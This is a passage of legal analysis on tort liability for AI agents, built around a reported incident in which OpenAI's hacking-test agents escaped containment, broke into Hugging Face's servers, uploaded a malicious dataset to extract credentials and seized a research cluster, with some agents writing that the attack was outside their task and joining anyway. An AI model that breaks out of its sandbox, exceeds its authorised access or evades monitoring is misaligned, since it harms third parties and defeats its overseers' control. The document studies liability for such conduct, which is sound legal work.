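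A command from an AI agent also travels as electricity or light, but it does damage through the instructions it carries, not through its energy. The same signal would be harmless if the receiving computer had no security flaw, whereas floodwater does damage without any instructions. A judge who wanted to extend the rule could answer that liability should depend on the danger, and that a working hacking agent is far more dangerous to a hospital than a tankful of water. That is a reasonable argument for changing the rule, but a judge who accepted it would have to give up the idea, on which the existing cases rest, that the thing that escapes does its harm physically.

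### Whether anything leaves the land

Even if software can be a dangerous thing, the model's weights stay where they are while it attacks. An agent that sends commands from a data centre has arguably not left it, just as a person who defrauds a bank by telephone has not left the house. Relying on *Stannard*, the developer would argue that the model, like the tyres, did not escape, and that only the commands did, like the fire.

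Hugging Face could reply that OpenAI's agents ran code on its servers, so programs as well as messages had passed from machines that OpenAI controlled to machines that it did not. But the agents had written those programs themselves, so OpenAI had brought the models into the data centre but not the programs. A judge might again say that the dangerous thing had produced something else, which then escaped.

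The older case of *Miles v Forest Rock Granite* (1918) helps Hugging Face. Blasting in a quarry threw rock onto a highway, where it hit a man. The Court of Appeal held the quarry company liable even though it had brought in the explosives, not the rock. This is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of *Stannard*, unless flying rock counts as part of the explosion. If it does, a claimant could argue that an attack program is likewise the direct work of the agent that wrote it.

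The need for an escape would also rule out some harms. When the July agents took over OpenAI's research cluster, they did not escape in the legal sense, because the cluster was OpenAI's own. A claim by a visitor injured by faulty equipment in the developer's laboratory would fail for the same reason as the inspector's claim in *Read v Lyons*. Another company with machines in the same data centre would have a better case, because its machines would be outside the developer's control. In *Hale v Jennings* (1938), a woman at a stall recovered damages after a chair flew off a nearby ride and hit her, although the stall and the ride were on the same fairground.

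A deliberate release is not an escape either. In *Rigby v Chief Constable of Northamptonshire* (1985), police fired a canister of CS gas into a shop to drive out a gunman, and the shop burned down. The judge held that the rule did not apply because the police had released the gas on purpose. A developer that deliberately lets an agent use the live internet could make the same argument, and the victim would have to rely on negligence or trespass. OpenAI could not argue this about the July attack, because it had meant to keep its agents off the internet.

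### Whether the victim needs an interest in land

Many companies rent space on someone else's servers and have no legal interest in the building. They probably cannot sue if the rule is a branch of private nuisance, as Lord Bingham said. In *Weller*, the case about the foot-and-mouth virus, the auctioneers also lost under *Rylands* because they had no interest in any land to which the virus could have escaped. Lord Leggatt's approach would give an owner of ruined equipment a better chance of recovering damages, since he thought the rule was not only about rights over land.

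Hugging Face could not recover its staff costs under either approach. Both require physical damage, so the company would again have to argue that altered data or a compromised server counts. In England it could cite *Whiteley*, where a hacker altered magnetic disks, but copying files would still not qualify as physical damage.

### Stolen weights and escaped organisms

The rule fits better when the dangerous thing itself leaves. If a thief carries a drive containing a model's weights out of a data centre, a tangible object has left the developer's control. A thief who copies the weights over a network leaves the original behind, although the copy is just as dangerous.

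The developer would then argue that the thief's crime is a defence. In *Rickards v Lothian* (1913), a stranger had blocked a top-floor washbasin and left the tap running, and the Privy Council held that the building's tenant was not liable for the flood below. The defence fails if the defendant should have foreseen the interference and guarded against it, but a claimant who argues this is in effect arguing negligence. English law is therefore less favourable to the victim than the Alaskan decision on stolen explosives. The defence would be much harder to use if an agent copied its own weights to an outside server, because the developer's own model could hardly count as a third party.

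An organism that leaves an AI-directed laboratory is the easiest of the three cases to bring under the rule. The table compares them, assuming an English court and a developer that runs the laboratory itself.

| Requirement | Agent sends commands from a data centre | Thief copies the weights over a network | Organism leaves the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous thing | Doubtful, because a signal is not tangible | Doubtful, for a similar reason | Yes, if it is a serious pathogen |
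| Non-natural use | Probably | Probably, if the model is dangerous enough | Yes |
| Escape | Doubtful, because the model stays put | Arguable, because a copy has left | Yes |
| Recoverable damage | Ruined equipment, and perhaps altered data | The same, wherever the thief uses the model | Infected livestock; illness in people is undecided |
| Third-party defence | No, if the agent acted alone | Probably | No, unless an outsider caused the escape |

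As under the American doctrine, the laboratory's neighbours would not have to prove anything about the model.

### Citron's reservoirs of data

In *Reservoirs of Danger* (2007), the law professor Danielle Citron applied *Rylands* to computer databases of personal information. She compared them to the reservoirs of the early industrial age, which were valuable to their owners but could ruin strangers when they leaked. She argued that companies holding such data should be strictly liable for leaks, because threats changed too quickly for judges to reliably say what level of security was reasonable, and some leaks would happen whatever a company did. Having to pay for every leak would also give companies a reason to collect less data.

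Her reasons apply well to hacking tests, where the right precautions are also unsettled and the developer decides how many tests to run. Her analogy is closer to the theft of weights than to the July intrusion, because in a data breach the information that causes the harm gets out, and usually a criminal then has to misuse it.

American courts have not taken up the proposal. They have mostly decided data-breach cases under negligence, contract and statute, as in *Dittman*, which concerned hospital employees' stolen data. In many cases, judges did not accept that people whose data had leaked had suffered any harm if they had not yet lost money. Citron and Daniel Solove addressed this problem in *Risk and Anxiety* (2018). Strict liability would not have solved it, because claimants would still have had to prove damage.

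### Australia, India and the United States

In *Burnie Port Authority v General Jones* (1994), the High Court of Australia abolished *Rylands* as a separate rule and made it part of negligence. A contractor's welders had set fire to insulating material in the port authority's building, and the fire destroyed another company's frozen vegetables stored there. The court still held the authority liable. Someone who controls premises and allows a dangerous activity on them must ensure that reasonable care is taken, even by independent contractors, and more dangerous activities require more care. An Australian developer that hired an outside firm to run a hacking test might therefore be liable for the firm's carelessness, but the victim would recover nothing if everyone had taken reasonable care.

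The Supreme Court of India adopted a stricter rule than *Rylands* in *M.C. Mehta v Union of India* (1987). The case arose after oleum gas leaked from a fertiliser company's plant in Delhi in December 1985, a year after the Bhopal disaster. The court held that an enterprise engaged in a hazardous or inherently dangerous activity is absolutely liable for the harm it causes, without the exceptions that apply under *Rylands*. It also said that a larger and more prosperous enterprise should pay more compensation. India's chief justice later suggested that these statements were not binding, but in 1996 the court rejected that view and applied the principle to chemical factories that had polluted a village's wells.

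Indian law would remove several of the difficulties an English claimant faces. The victim would not have to show that anything had escaped from land, and the developer could not blame a thief. However, the court was concerned with industries that threaten the health and safety of workers and people living nearby. An agent that shut down a hospital might qualify by analogy, but a company that had lost only data and staff time would have a much weaker case.

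American states were divided from the start. Massachusetts and Minnesota accepted *Rylands* within a few years. In *Losee v. Buchanan* (1873), New York's Commission of Appeals refused to apply it to a steam boiler that had exploded and landed on a neighbour's property. The judge reasoned that everyone gains from factories and machinery and accepts some risk in return. Most states later moved to the wider doctrine of abnormally dangerous activities.

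### What British official bodies have said

In a July 2025 discussion paper, the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, raised the possibility of an AI system causing harm for which nobody is liable. PPC Land's *Law Commission publishes discussion paper on AI legal challenges* quotes the Commission's concern about systems that are "increasingly autonomous and adaptive". MLex's *UK Law Commission highlights AI’s impact on law, potential remedies* (2025) noted that the paper did not propose reforms. The Commission is also reviewing product liability, and the law firm Freshfields reports that the review will consider AI.

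The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, was more confident. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, its July 2026 statement by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, covers harm that nobody intended. It appeared at about the time OpenAI disclosed the attack. According to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), the Taskforce concluded that English law can largely deal with such harm without a special liability regime.

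Matthew Lavy, who led the drafting, told the Law Society Gazette that the statement describes the law as it is, not as it should be. He also said that in practice somebody has usually decided to use the AI, and that this decision causes most harm. This addresses the concern about finding a defendant, especially for an unreleased model, because the company that built the model also chose to run it. But identifying the company does not help a victim if the company was careful.

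*Rylands* could fill that gap, but the UK Human Rights Blog considers a new strict liability for escaped AI unlikely. It expects most incidents to support a negligence claim, and thinks trespass to goods (direct interference with belongings) may cover some of the rest. In *Al-Masarir v Saudi Arabia* (2026), the High Court held Saudi Arabia liable in trespass for infecting a critic's phones with spyware. That infection was deliberate, though, and no English court has yet ruled on an unintended intrusion.

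In *Transco*, Lord Walker warned against assuming that strict liability is unnecessary whenever a negligence claim would also succeed, because proving carelessness against a powerful company can be difficult and expensive. Lord Leggatt repeated the point in 2026, and it applies especially to a developer that holds nearly all the evidence about its own tests.

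## Whether a developer answers for the model's own acts

Vicarious liability makes one person liable for another's tort because of a relationship between them, usually employment. If OpenAI had given its hacking exercises to a human employee, and he had left the test machines and broken into Hugging Face, Hugging Face could make OpenAI pay without showing that the company had chosen, trained or supervised him badly. Since AI agents carried out the July attack, Hugging Face would have to persuade a court to extend vicarious liability to models.

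### When an employer pays

The claimant must prove that the employee committed a tort within the scope of employment. The employer's own care is irrelevant because, as a California appeal court reasoned in *Bailey v. Filco* (1996), the employer's enterprise "creates inevitable risks as a part of doing business" (quoted in Justia's *CACI No. 3701. Tort Liability Asserted Against Principal*).

Employers mostly dispute whether the employee's act was within the scope of employment. Under section 7.07 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006), an act is outside that scope when it is part of an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. California's test is wider. Under the jury instruction in Forms Workflow's *3722. Scope of Employment*, an unauthorised act can qualify if it arose from "a risk inherent in or created by the enterprise".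 Justia's *CACI No. 3722. Scope of Employment* quotes decisions under which even a crime, or an act against the employer's express orders, may fall within the scope.

But an employer is vicariously liable for an employee's wrong only if the job did more than provide an opportunity for it. In *Mary M. v. City of Los Angeles* (1991), the California Supreme Court held the city liable for a police sergeant who raped a motorist he had stopped, because the risk came with the power the city had given him. In *Lisa M. v. Henry Mayo Newhall Memorial Hospital* (1995), it refused to hold a hospital vicariously liable for a technician who molested a patient during an ultrasound, because his motives had nothing to do with the work. English courts draw a similar line. In *WM Morrison v Various Claimants* (2020), an auditor with a grudge against a supermarket chain published the payroll data of nearly 100,000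 colleagues, and the UK Supreme Court held that the chain was not vicariously liable for the disclosure.

A human tester who attacked Hugging Face to learn how OpenAI would grade his exercises would have stayed much closer to his assigned work than that auditor did. A California court could well decide that a hacking test creates the risk of an attack on the wrong computer.

### Why a model is not an employee

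Vicarious liability requires a tort by someone else, and a model cannot commit one because it is not a legal person and owes nobody a duty. Section 2296 of California's Civil Code allows "any person" to be an agent, and a comment in the Restatement (Third) of Agency treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025) notes that the legal system always directs its commands at human beings, even when it protects animals.

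Companies have tried to use this gap. The California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025) recounts how Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument and awarded the passenger about 812 Canadian dollars. However, it held the airline liable for its own negligence in failing to take reasonable care that the chatbot was accurate, not vicariously liable for the chatbot's acts.

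Making the model a legal person would not solve the problem. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes Shruti Rajagopalan's argument that personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient. Nonhuman legal persons, from Roman corporations to Hindu idols, have always acted through human officeholders whom the law can question, prosecute and replace. A model has no such officeholders, and it would need its own money to pay damages.

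### Treating the model as if it were an employee

Several scholars would hold the company liable when its model does something that would have been a tort if a human employee had done it, without changing the model's legal status. Ramakrishnan cites a version of this proposal by Anat Lior. Mihailis Diamantis's *Employed Algorithms* (2023), which Herbosch lists among the proposals for AI liability, would treat an algorithm like an employee of the company that controls and benefits from it.

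In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) defend this approach by separating legal status from attribution. A corporation has no mind, but courts attribute its employees' intentions to it because they need to hold powerful organisations to account. Gervais and Nay think courts can do the same with a model's conduct without giving the model any rights. In *Machines Without Principals*, Vladeck (2014) likewise described existing machines as agents or instruments of the people and companies behind them, though he expected fully autonomous machines to need different treatment.

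The best argument for the proposal is that replacing an employee with software should not reduce what a company owes its neighbours. The proposal would also close much of the gap in the available remedies, since a model's fraud would count as an intentional tort.

Ramakrishnan concedes that advantage but thinks the rule would leave other gaps. In one of his examples, an agent told to buy party supplies defrauds a stranger in an unrelated conversation. He thinks it would be very strained to call that fraud part of the agent's job. The gap is even clearer when a thief uses stolen weights, because the model is then working for the thief. He compares a model that has left its developer's control to a young person who gets training from a charity and later commits a tort while working for someone else.

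### What counts as a careless model

Ramakrishnan sees little difficulty where a model does something that would be an intentional tort if a human did it, such as hiring a hitman. Negligence is harder because a model may produce a medical diagnosis without any process that a court could recognise as weighing risks, so the court could not find that it weighed them badly.

One suggestion is to compare the model's error rate with that of competent humans. Ramakrishnan answers that the comparison becomes circular once most doctors use the same model, because its error rate is then the professional standard. The comparison is also unavailable for tasks that no human does. His hypothetical example is a general-purpose assistant that runs a house and malfunctions, so that the house burns down. He sees no principled way to decide which other AI agents should set the standard for it.

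This objection is stronger for unreleased models. Suppose a developer uses an in-house model to monitor its hacking agents, and the model fails to detect an agent's escape. Comparing the model with a human guard doesn't help, because no person could have read tens of thousands of messages in time. The closest equivalents are other companies' monitoring models, but their error rates may be secret.

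Judging the model's conduct can also divert attention from the developer's own mistakes. Suppose a developer gives a laboratory model a faulty safety database, and the model reasonably relies on it to design an experiment that poisons the neighbours. The developer would not be vicariously liable, because the model behaved reasonably, even though the developer's mistake caused the accident. Ramakrishnan makes this point with a chatbot that takes its advice on mushrooms from an unreliable database.

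The objection hardly affects the July attack, because a person who deliberately took over another company's server would commit a wrong under any standard. A court would therefore not have to decide what counts as reasonable care for a hacking agent.

### Which company would be the employer

Ramakrishnan also objects that some of the many companies that contribute to a model could not plausibly count as its employer, or "principal". He mentions a testing firm that grossly fails to notice a model's tendency to defraud people, a supplier of bad training data, and a cloud company that keeps providing computing power despite strong evidence of harm. He thinks there is a compelling case for making such companies pay when their conduct is bad enough, which vicarious liability would not do.

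This is a good reason to keep negligence, but a poor reason to excuse the developer of an unreleased model from answering for its acts. With a released model, the developer and the customer can each argue that the agent was working for the other. In July, OpenAI trained the models, set the exercises, ran the agents and could stop them at any time. It also expected to benefit from the results. Diamantis's conditions of control and benefit would both point to OpenAI as the responsible party.

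The possible fault of other companies would not prevent a developer from being liable for its model's acts. If a delivery driver injures someone, the driver's employer is liable even if the victim can also sue the garage that repaired the brakes badly. Similarly, Hugging Face could treat OpenAI as the agents' employer and also bring a negligence claim against a supplier whose software let the agents out.

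The larger obstacle is that a judge would have to drop the requirement that the wrongdoer be human. Courts have extended vicarious liability to new relationships before, but always between legal persons.

### Objective standards for risky agents

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, apply the legal standard to the people who design and use AI. They argue that AI programs do not have intentions in the way humans do, so a law that depends on intention might let the programs' users escape liability. They propose that courts ascribe intentions to a program by presuming that it intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a law requires recklessness, knowledge or purpose from a human, they would require reasonable care from the people who design, maintain and use the program.

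These two methods could lead to different results for Hugging Face. If the court presumed that the agents had intended the break-in and attributed that intention to OpenAI, the company would be liable however careful it had been. If the court asked whether OpenAI had designed and run the test reasonably, the claim would resemble ordinary negligence. Ayres and Balkin apply a reasonable-care standard in their examples, which concern defamation and copyright. They would also let a court examine the decision to use AI in the first place, which would help a claimant who argues that a test should never have gone ahead.

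Ayres and Balkin say the law often requires a guilty state of mind to protect human liberty. For example, a speaker who fears liability for an innocent mistake may say nothing. Their argument that a program has no liberty to lose is persuasive, but the defendant is still a person or a company. Hacking laws require intent partly to protect people who enter a system by accident, and the owner of a harmless web crawler may need that protection as much as someone who mistypes an address. Judges also cannot replace "intentionally" in a statute with "unreasonably", so much of Ayres and Balkin's proposal would need legislation.

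Ramakrishnan rejects their premise. He thinks an AI agent that can pursue ends in service of its goals can have an intention in the relevant sense, even if it is not conscious. But he concludes that liability should depend mainly on the developer's care, so the disagreement matters less in practice than it seems to.

### The keeper of a wild animal

Animal law makes keepers liable for harm done by animals, which cannot themselves commit torts. Under section 22 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, the owner or possessor of a wild animal is strictly liable for the physical harm it causes. In *Baugh v. Beatty* (1949), a chimpanzee bit a four-year-old at a circus, and a California appeal court held that the keeper's care was no defence. Section 23 applies the same rule to any other animal if its owner knows, or has reason to know, that it has dangerous tendencies abnormal for its kind.

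The analogy to liability for animals suits unreleased models in two ways. Liability depends on possession, so no sale is required. The court also does not have to decide whether the animal behaved reasonably, so it would not need to define how a careful model behaves.

Section 23 is probably the better comparison, because one model may be far more dangerous than another. A claimant would have to prove what the developer knew about the particular model. An escape by one agent reveals a lot about other agents running on identical copies of the model, whereas a dog's bite reveals little about its littermates. The claimant would still need to show that the earlier incident involved the same version of the model. OpenAI's first warnings came from agents in training, and further training may have changed the model before the July test.

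English law also covers animals that are dangerous only in particular circumstances. In *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003), something frightened a group of horses, which broke out of their field and collided with a car. The House of Lords held the keepers liable under the Animals Act 1971, although they had not been careless, because horses are known to bolt when they panic. Many of the July agents were given exercises that could not be solved. A claimant could argue that breaking the rules under that kind of pressure is a comparable characteristic, if the developer knew about it.

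However, the American rule covers only physical harm, so it would do little for Hugging Face. A judge who wanted to impose strict liability for a dangerous test could also use the doctrine of abnormally dangerous activities, without deciding whether software is like a wild animal.

### Torts that require intent or knowledge

Some of the claims that best fit a break-in require a particular state of mind, and none of these strict liability theories would establish it.

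| Claim | State of mind the claimant must prove |
|---|---|
| Trespass to chattels | Intent to use or interfere with the belongings |
| Deceit | Knowledge that a statement was false, or recklessness about its truth, and intent that the victim rely on it |
| Federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, for unauthorised access | Intentional access |
| California Penal Code section 502, for most forms of computer access | Knowing access |

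A claimant could rely on what OpenAI's staff knew about earlier escapes to argue intent, because the law treats people as intending a result if they know it is substantially certain to follow. In *Garratt v. Dailey* (1955), a five-year-old moved a chair as a woman was about to sit down, and the Washington Supreme Court held that he would be liable for battery if he had known she would try to sit where it had been. But a comment in the 2010 Restatement would limit this rule to harm that is substantially certain to reach a particular victim or a small, localised group. By July OpenAI knew agents could get out, but it had little reason to be certain that they would enter Hugging Face's servers.

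When the company learned of an incident also matters. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is sued over the rogue agents that hacked Hugging Face*, reports that an attack on RubyGems, a public library of software packages, took place in May but came to light only after July. The attack is evidence of OpenAI's intentions during the test only if somebody at the company already knew about it.

Gervais and Nay note that courts sometimes combine what different employees know. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court let a jury do this when deciding whether a bank had knowingly failed to report large cash withdrawals. In *United States v. Science Applications International* (2010), another federal appeals court refused to let the government prove fraud by combining what innocent employees each knew. A claimant could also allege wilful blindness. Under *Global-Tech v. SEB*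 (2011), the defendant must have believed that a fact was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it, so failing to follow up an alert properly is not enough.

Intent could also come from the company's instructions. OpenAI told its agents to hack and made them less likely to refuse, but it told them to attack test machines that it had authorized them to attack, which is not a tort. The argument for intent would be much stronger if a developer told an agent to obtain a competitor's private data and let it choose the method.

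Contract law goes further. Gervais and Nay explain that when software makes a contract that no human has reviewed, the decision to use it for transactions supplies the necessary intent. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), where a trading program sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price, Singapore's Court of Appeal looked at what the programmer had known and believed. That approach works for a program that follows fixed rules its programmer can read, but it is much less useful for a model that gets onto the internet on its own.

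The remaining possibility is to attribute the model's own apparent state of mind to the company. Gervais and Nay tested whether AI agents behave in ways that would lead courts to infer purpose if a human did the same. They asked an agent to build a web server with a login system, then caused failures such as missing software and corrupted settings. In 50 trials, the agent never switched to a different goal, and it almost always tried a new approach instead of repeating a failed command.

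This is reasonable evidence that an agent can pursue a goal persistently, but not that it knows when it lacks permission. The July records are better evidence on that point, because some agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and joined in anyway. If an employee had written such a note, a jury would probably treat it as proof of knowledge. But other agents may not have written anything similar, and an agent's written reasoning may not accurately explain its behaviour.

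The legal weakness is more serious. An agent's knowledge counts as the principal's only if the law recognises the agent, so this argument faces the same obstacle as vicarious liability. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes a legal fiction for tracing culpability through AI systems that are not legal persons, but a court or legislature would first have to adopt it.

### California Civil Code section 1714.46

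Under California Civil Code section 1714.46, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant "who developed, modified, or used artificial intelligence" that allegedly harmed the claimant may not argue "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The section defines artificial intelligence broadly, as a machine-based system with some level of autonomy that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs that can affect physical or virtual environments.

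The bill's author was concerned about chatbots that had encouraged children to harm themselves, according to her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025). But the section does not require a sale or release, so it covers a developer that runs its own unreleased model.

The California law prevents a developer from telling a jury that nobody is responsible because the agent made its own decision. It may change few results, since the state's Senate Rules Committee knew of no defendant that had won with that argument. Business groups feared that the law would also exclude any evidence about how an AI system had behaved. In September 2025, the Senate amended the bill to make clear which defences remain. A developer can still offer evidence on causation and foreseeability, and can argue that somebody else was partly at fault. OpenAI could therefore blame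 a flaw in another company's software.

The section only removes a defence. It does not create a new cause of action, so the claimant must still prove every element of negligence, trespass or some other claim. A developer that took reasonable care can defeat a negligence claim without mentioning the agent's autonomy. The section also does not make the agent an employee or relax the rule on pure economic loss.

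The outcome is less clear when the claim requires intent. A private lawsuit over the July attack cites the section and, as Constantin reports, alleges that OpenAI is responsible for its agents' conduct. If OpenAI replied that it had never intended the break-in, the claimant could argue that this is the forbidden defence in different words. OpenAI would have the better argument, because the claimant must prove intent, and denying intent is different from claiming that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

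## Computer-intrusion and public nuisance claims in the California lawsuits

The owner of a hacked computer can also sue over the break-in itself. In California, the main claims are trespass to chattels and claims under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and section 502 of the state's Penal Code. The two statutes let victims recover many costs that they can't recover in negligence. But all three claims require intent or knowledge, which is hard to prove against a developer whose agents escaped from a test.

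By mid-November 2026, a nonprofit and the state of California had each sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the July attack. Hugging Face has brought none of the computer-intrusion or public nuisance claims, and neither lawsuit seeks damages for the companies whose systems the agents entered.

### Trespass to chattels

To succeed in a claim for trespass to chattels, the claimant must prove that the defendant intentionally interfered with a movable belonging, such as a car or a server, without consent and caused harm. Trespass to land doesn't require harm, so someone who walks across a stranger's lawn commits it even if the grass is undamaged.

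The California Supreme Court applied this harm requirement to computers in *Intel v. Hamidi*, the case about a former employee's mass emails. It refused Intel an injunction by four votes to three, because the messages had not damaged or slowed the company's computers and did not threaten to. The court distinguished *Thrifty-Tel v. Bezenek* (1996), in which teenagers' automated search for telephone access codes had overburdened a phone company's system and shut out some of its customers.

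Hugging Face could meet the requirement for the machines it had to rebuild, at least if it lost the use of them for a substantial time. It could then claim the cost of repair and the value of the lost use. Copying files from a server that kept working would not be enough. Under *Hamidi*, neither would the time its staff spent investigating.

### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The federal statute is mainly a criminal law, but section 1030(g) lets anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation sue for compensation and an injunction. Hugging Face would probably rely on the provision that bans intentionally accessing a computer without authorization and obtaining information from it.

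In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the US Supreme Court treated authorization under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act as a yes-or-no question of whether a person may access a system or part of it. A police sergeant who looked up a number plate for money did not violate the Act, because he was entitled to use the database. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), a federal appeals court in California concluded that collecting data from public web pages probably did not violate it either. An agent that downloads Hugging Face's public datasets therefore does not violate the Act, but using someone else's login to reach private ones is unauthorized access, probably even if the owner carelessly left the login exposed.

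Most civil claimants must also show at least $5,000 of loss within a year. Under the Act, loss includes the reasonable cost of responding to an intrusion, assessing the damage and restoring the system, and revenue lost when a service is interrupted. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the same appeals court counted the time Facebook's staff had spent dealing with a company that kept using the site after Facebook told it to stop. Hugging Face hired forensic specialists and rebuilt machines, so it would almost certainly meet the threshold.

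The Act can also protect people who do not own the hacked computer. In *Theofel v. Farey-Jones* (2004), lawyers used an improper subpoena to read a company's emails on its internet provider's server, and the court held that people with rights to the data could sue. The online shop in the earlier example, which could not trade for two days because an agent wiped its hosting company's disks, might therefore recover its lost sales under the Act, though it probably could not in negligence.

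### California Penal Code section 502

California's statute does not require a minimum loss. It prohibits, among other things, knowingly accessing a computer without permission, copying its data, and introducing a "contaminant" such as a virus. The owner or lessee of the computer or data can sue, and compensation expressly includes reasonable spending to check whether the intruder altered anything. An account's owner can therefore claim the cost of checking even if an agent accessed the account and changed nothing.

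The statute also covers someone who knowingly "causes" a computer to be accessed, which seems to fit a developer whose software does the hacking. Under section 7 of the Penal Code, a defendant acts knowingly if it knows the relevant facts, even if it does not know its conduct is illegal. OpenAI would answer that it did not know the relevant facts either, since it learned only after the attack that its agents had been inside Hugging Face's servers.

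Section 502 makes a parent liable, within limits, for a child's violation. The legislature wrote no such rule for software, so a court might hesitate to create one.

| | Trespass to chattels | Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Section 502 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental state | Intent to interfere | Intentional access | Knowledge, for most violations |
| Harm required | Damage to the computer or loss of its use | Usually $5,000 of loss in a year | Some damage or loss |
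| Who can sue | Whoever owns or possesses the computer | Anyone who suffers damage or loss | Owner or lessee of the computer or data |
| Money available | Repair and loss of use; punitive damages for malice, oppression or fraud | Economic losses, including the cost of responding | Compensation, including the cost of checking; lawyers' fees; punitive damages for malice, oppression or fraud |
| Injunction | Yes | Yes | Yes |
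| Usual time limit | Three years | Two years | Three years |

### LASST v. OpenAI

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit, sued OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation on 29 September 2026. According to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026), LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, decided that somebody should sue after Hugging Face indicated that it would not and the chip maker Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face. LASST says that, to its knowledge, no AI agent has hacked LASST's own computers.

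Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the complaint at length. LASST alleges that OpenAI broke section 502 by accessing Hugging Face's systems or causing its agents to do so, by taking or using data, and by introducing a contaminant. The contaminant is presumably a malicious dataset that the agents uploaded, which made Hugging Face's servers disclose credentials and other confidential information.

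*OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports LASST's allegations that the agents themselves accessed the systems "knowingly" and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused this "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". The first allegation helps LASST only if a court attributes the agents' apparent knowledge to the company. To support the second, LASST cites OpenAI's decisions to disable its cyber guardrails and to give the agents tasks they could not solve as intended.

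Those decisions are good evidence that OpenAI took a risk, but not that anyone there strongly suspected a break-in and chose not to check, as wilful blindness requires. LASST also cites section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, which stops OpenAI from blaming the agents' autonomy but does not prove what its staff knew.

### How a group that was not hacked can sue

Only owners and lessees can sue under Section 502, so LASST sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. A claimant can use the ban on unlawful practices to enforce almost any other law. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the California Supreme Court allowed such a claim over violations of a federal banking statute, even though Congress had repealed customers' right to sue under that statute.

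LASST also calls OpenAI's conduct unfair because outsiders bear the consequences of its unsafe decisions. Lotz reports that the complaint alludes to a letter in which OpenAI and other technology leaders urged organizations to make cyber defence an immediate priority.

Since 2004, private claimants under the Unfair Competition Law have also had to show that they lost money or property because of the practice. LASST says its staff "diverted dozens of hours of work" from other projects to explain the incident to regulators, civil society and the public, and that it has given three briefings. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face* quotes the complaint's claim that the group was "required to divert resources from its normal activities".

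The leading case, *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), supports this theory. A doctors' association had spent 200 to 250 hours of staff time responding to an insurer's policy on out-of-network referrals. The California Supreme Court held that an organization can sue if it spends resources to counter unfair competition that threatens its existing mission. Money spent on the lawsuit or on preparing it does not count.

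OpenAI is still likely to contest LASST's standing. It could argue that LASST did not divert any resources, because briefing regulators about dangerous technology is its normal work. Playtech's *OpenAI este dată în judecată după atacul asupra Hugging Face* notes that LASST had opposed OpenAI before. OpenAI could also argue that LASST's research for three briefings on the attack was hard to separate from research for a complaint about it.

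LASST can reply that the doctors' association was also doing its normal work when it advised its members. The law sets no minimum loss, so dozens of hours may be enough. LASST seems to have a reasonable chance of surviving an early motion to dismiss, but it would later need time records showing which projects lost staff and when it began to prepare the lawsuit. A federal court would probably be less receptive, because the US Supreme Court held in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024) that an organization cannot "spend its way into standing". That rule does not bind California's courts.

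### What LASST's injunction would change

LASST could not have won damages under the Unfair Competition Law, under which private claimants can get only injunctions and the return of money or property taken from them. It asks for an injunction and lawyers' fees. One order it proposes would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" any computer without authorization, directly or through its AI agents.

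OpenAI must already obey section 502, so that order would mainly add the threat of punishment for contempt. The order also repeats the word "knowingly", so if agents escaped again and OpenAI did not know, the parties would repeat their current argument about knowledge. Whitmer told Lotz that he wants developers to change their development processes. An order requiring particular precautions, such as cutting hacking tests off from the internet, would bring about such changes more directly, but the judge would have to decide which precautions are good enough.

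LASST must also show that the conduct is likely to recur. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* that LASST lists several other hacks in its complaint and argues that the agents will probably break out again unless the court intervenes. OpenAI can point to the safeguards it has added since July, but it will have difficulty arguing that the danger has passed, because an agent reportedly got past its controls again on 20 September, nine days before LASST sued.

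An OpenAI spokesperson called the attack "a serious incident" but said the lawsuit was "completely without merit". No ruling in the case had been reported by mid-November.

### What makes a nuisance public

The state's case relies partly on public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right or interest the public shares. Typical examples are a blocked highway or a polluted river. Section 3479 of California's Civil Code defines nuisance broadly to include anything that harms health or obstructs the free use of property. A nuisance is public if it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people at once.

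In *People ex rel. Gallo v. Acuna* (1997), the California Supreme Court held that an interference must be substantial and unreasonable to be a public nuisance. The court upheld an injunction against gang members who had taken over a San Jose neighbourhood. A judge decides whether an interference is unreasonable by weighing the gravity of the harm against the social value of the defendant's conduct.

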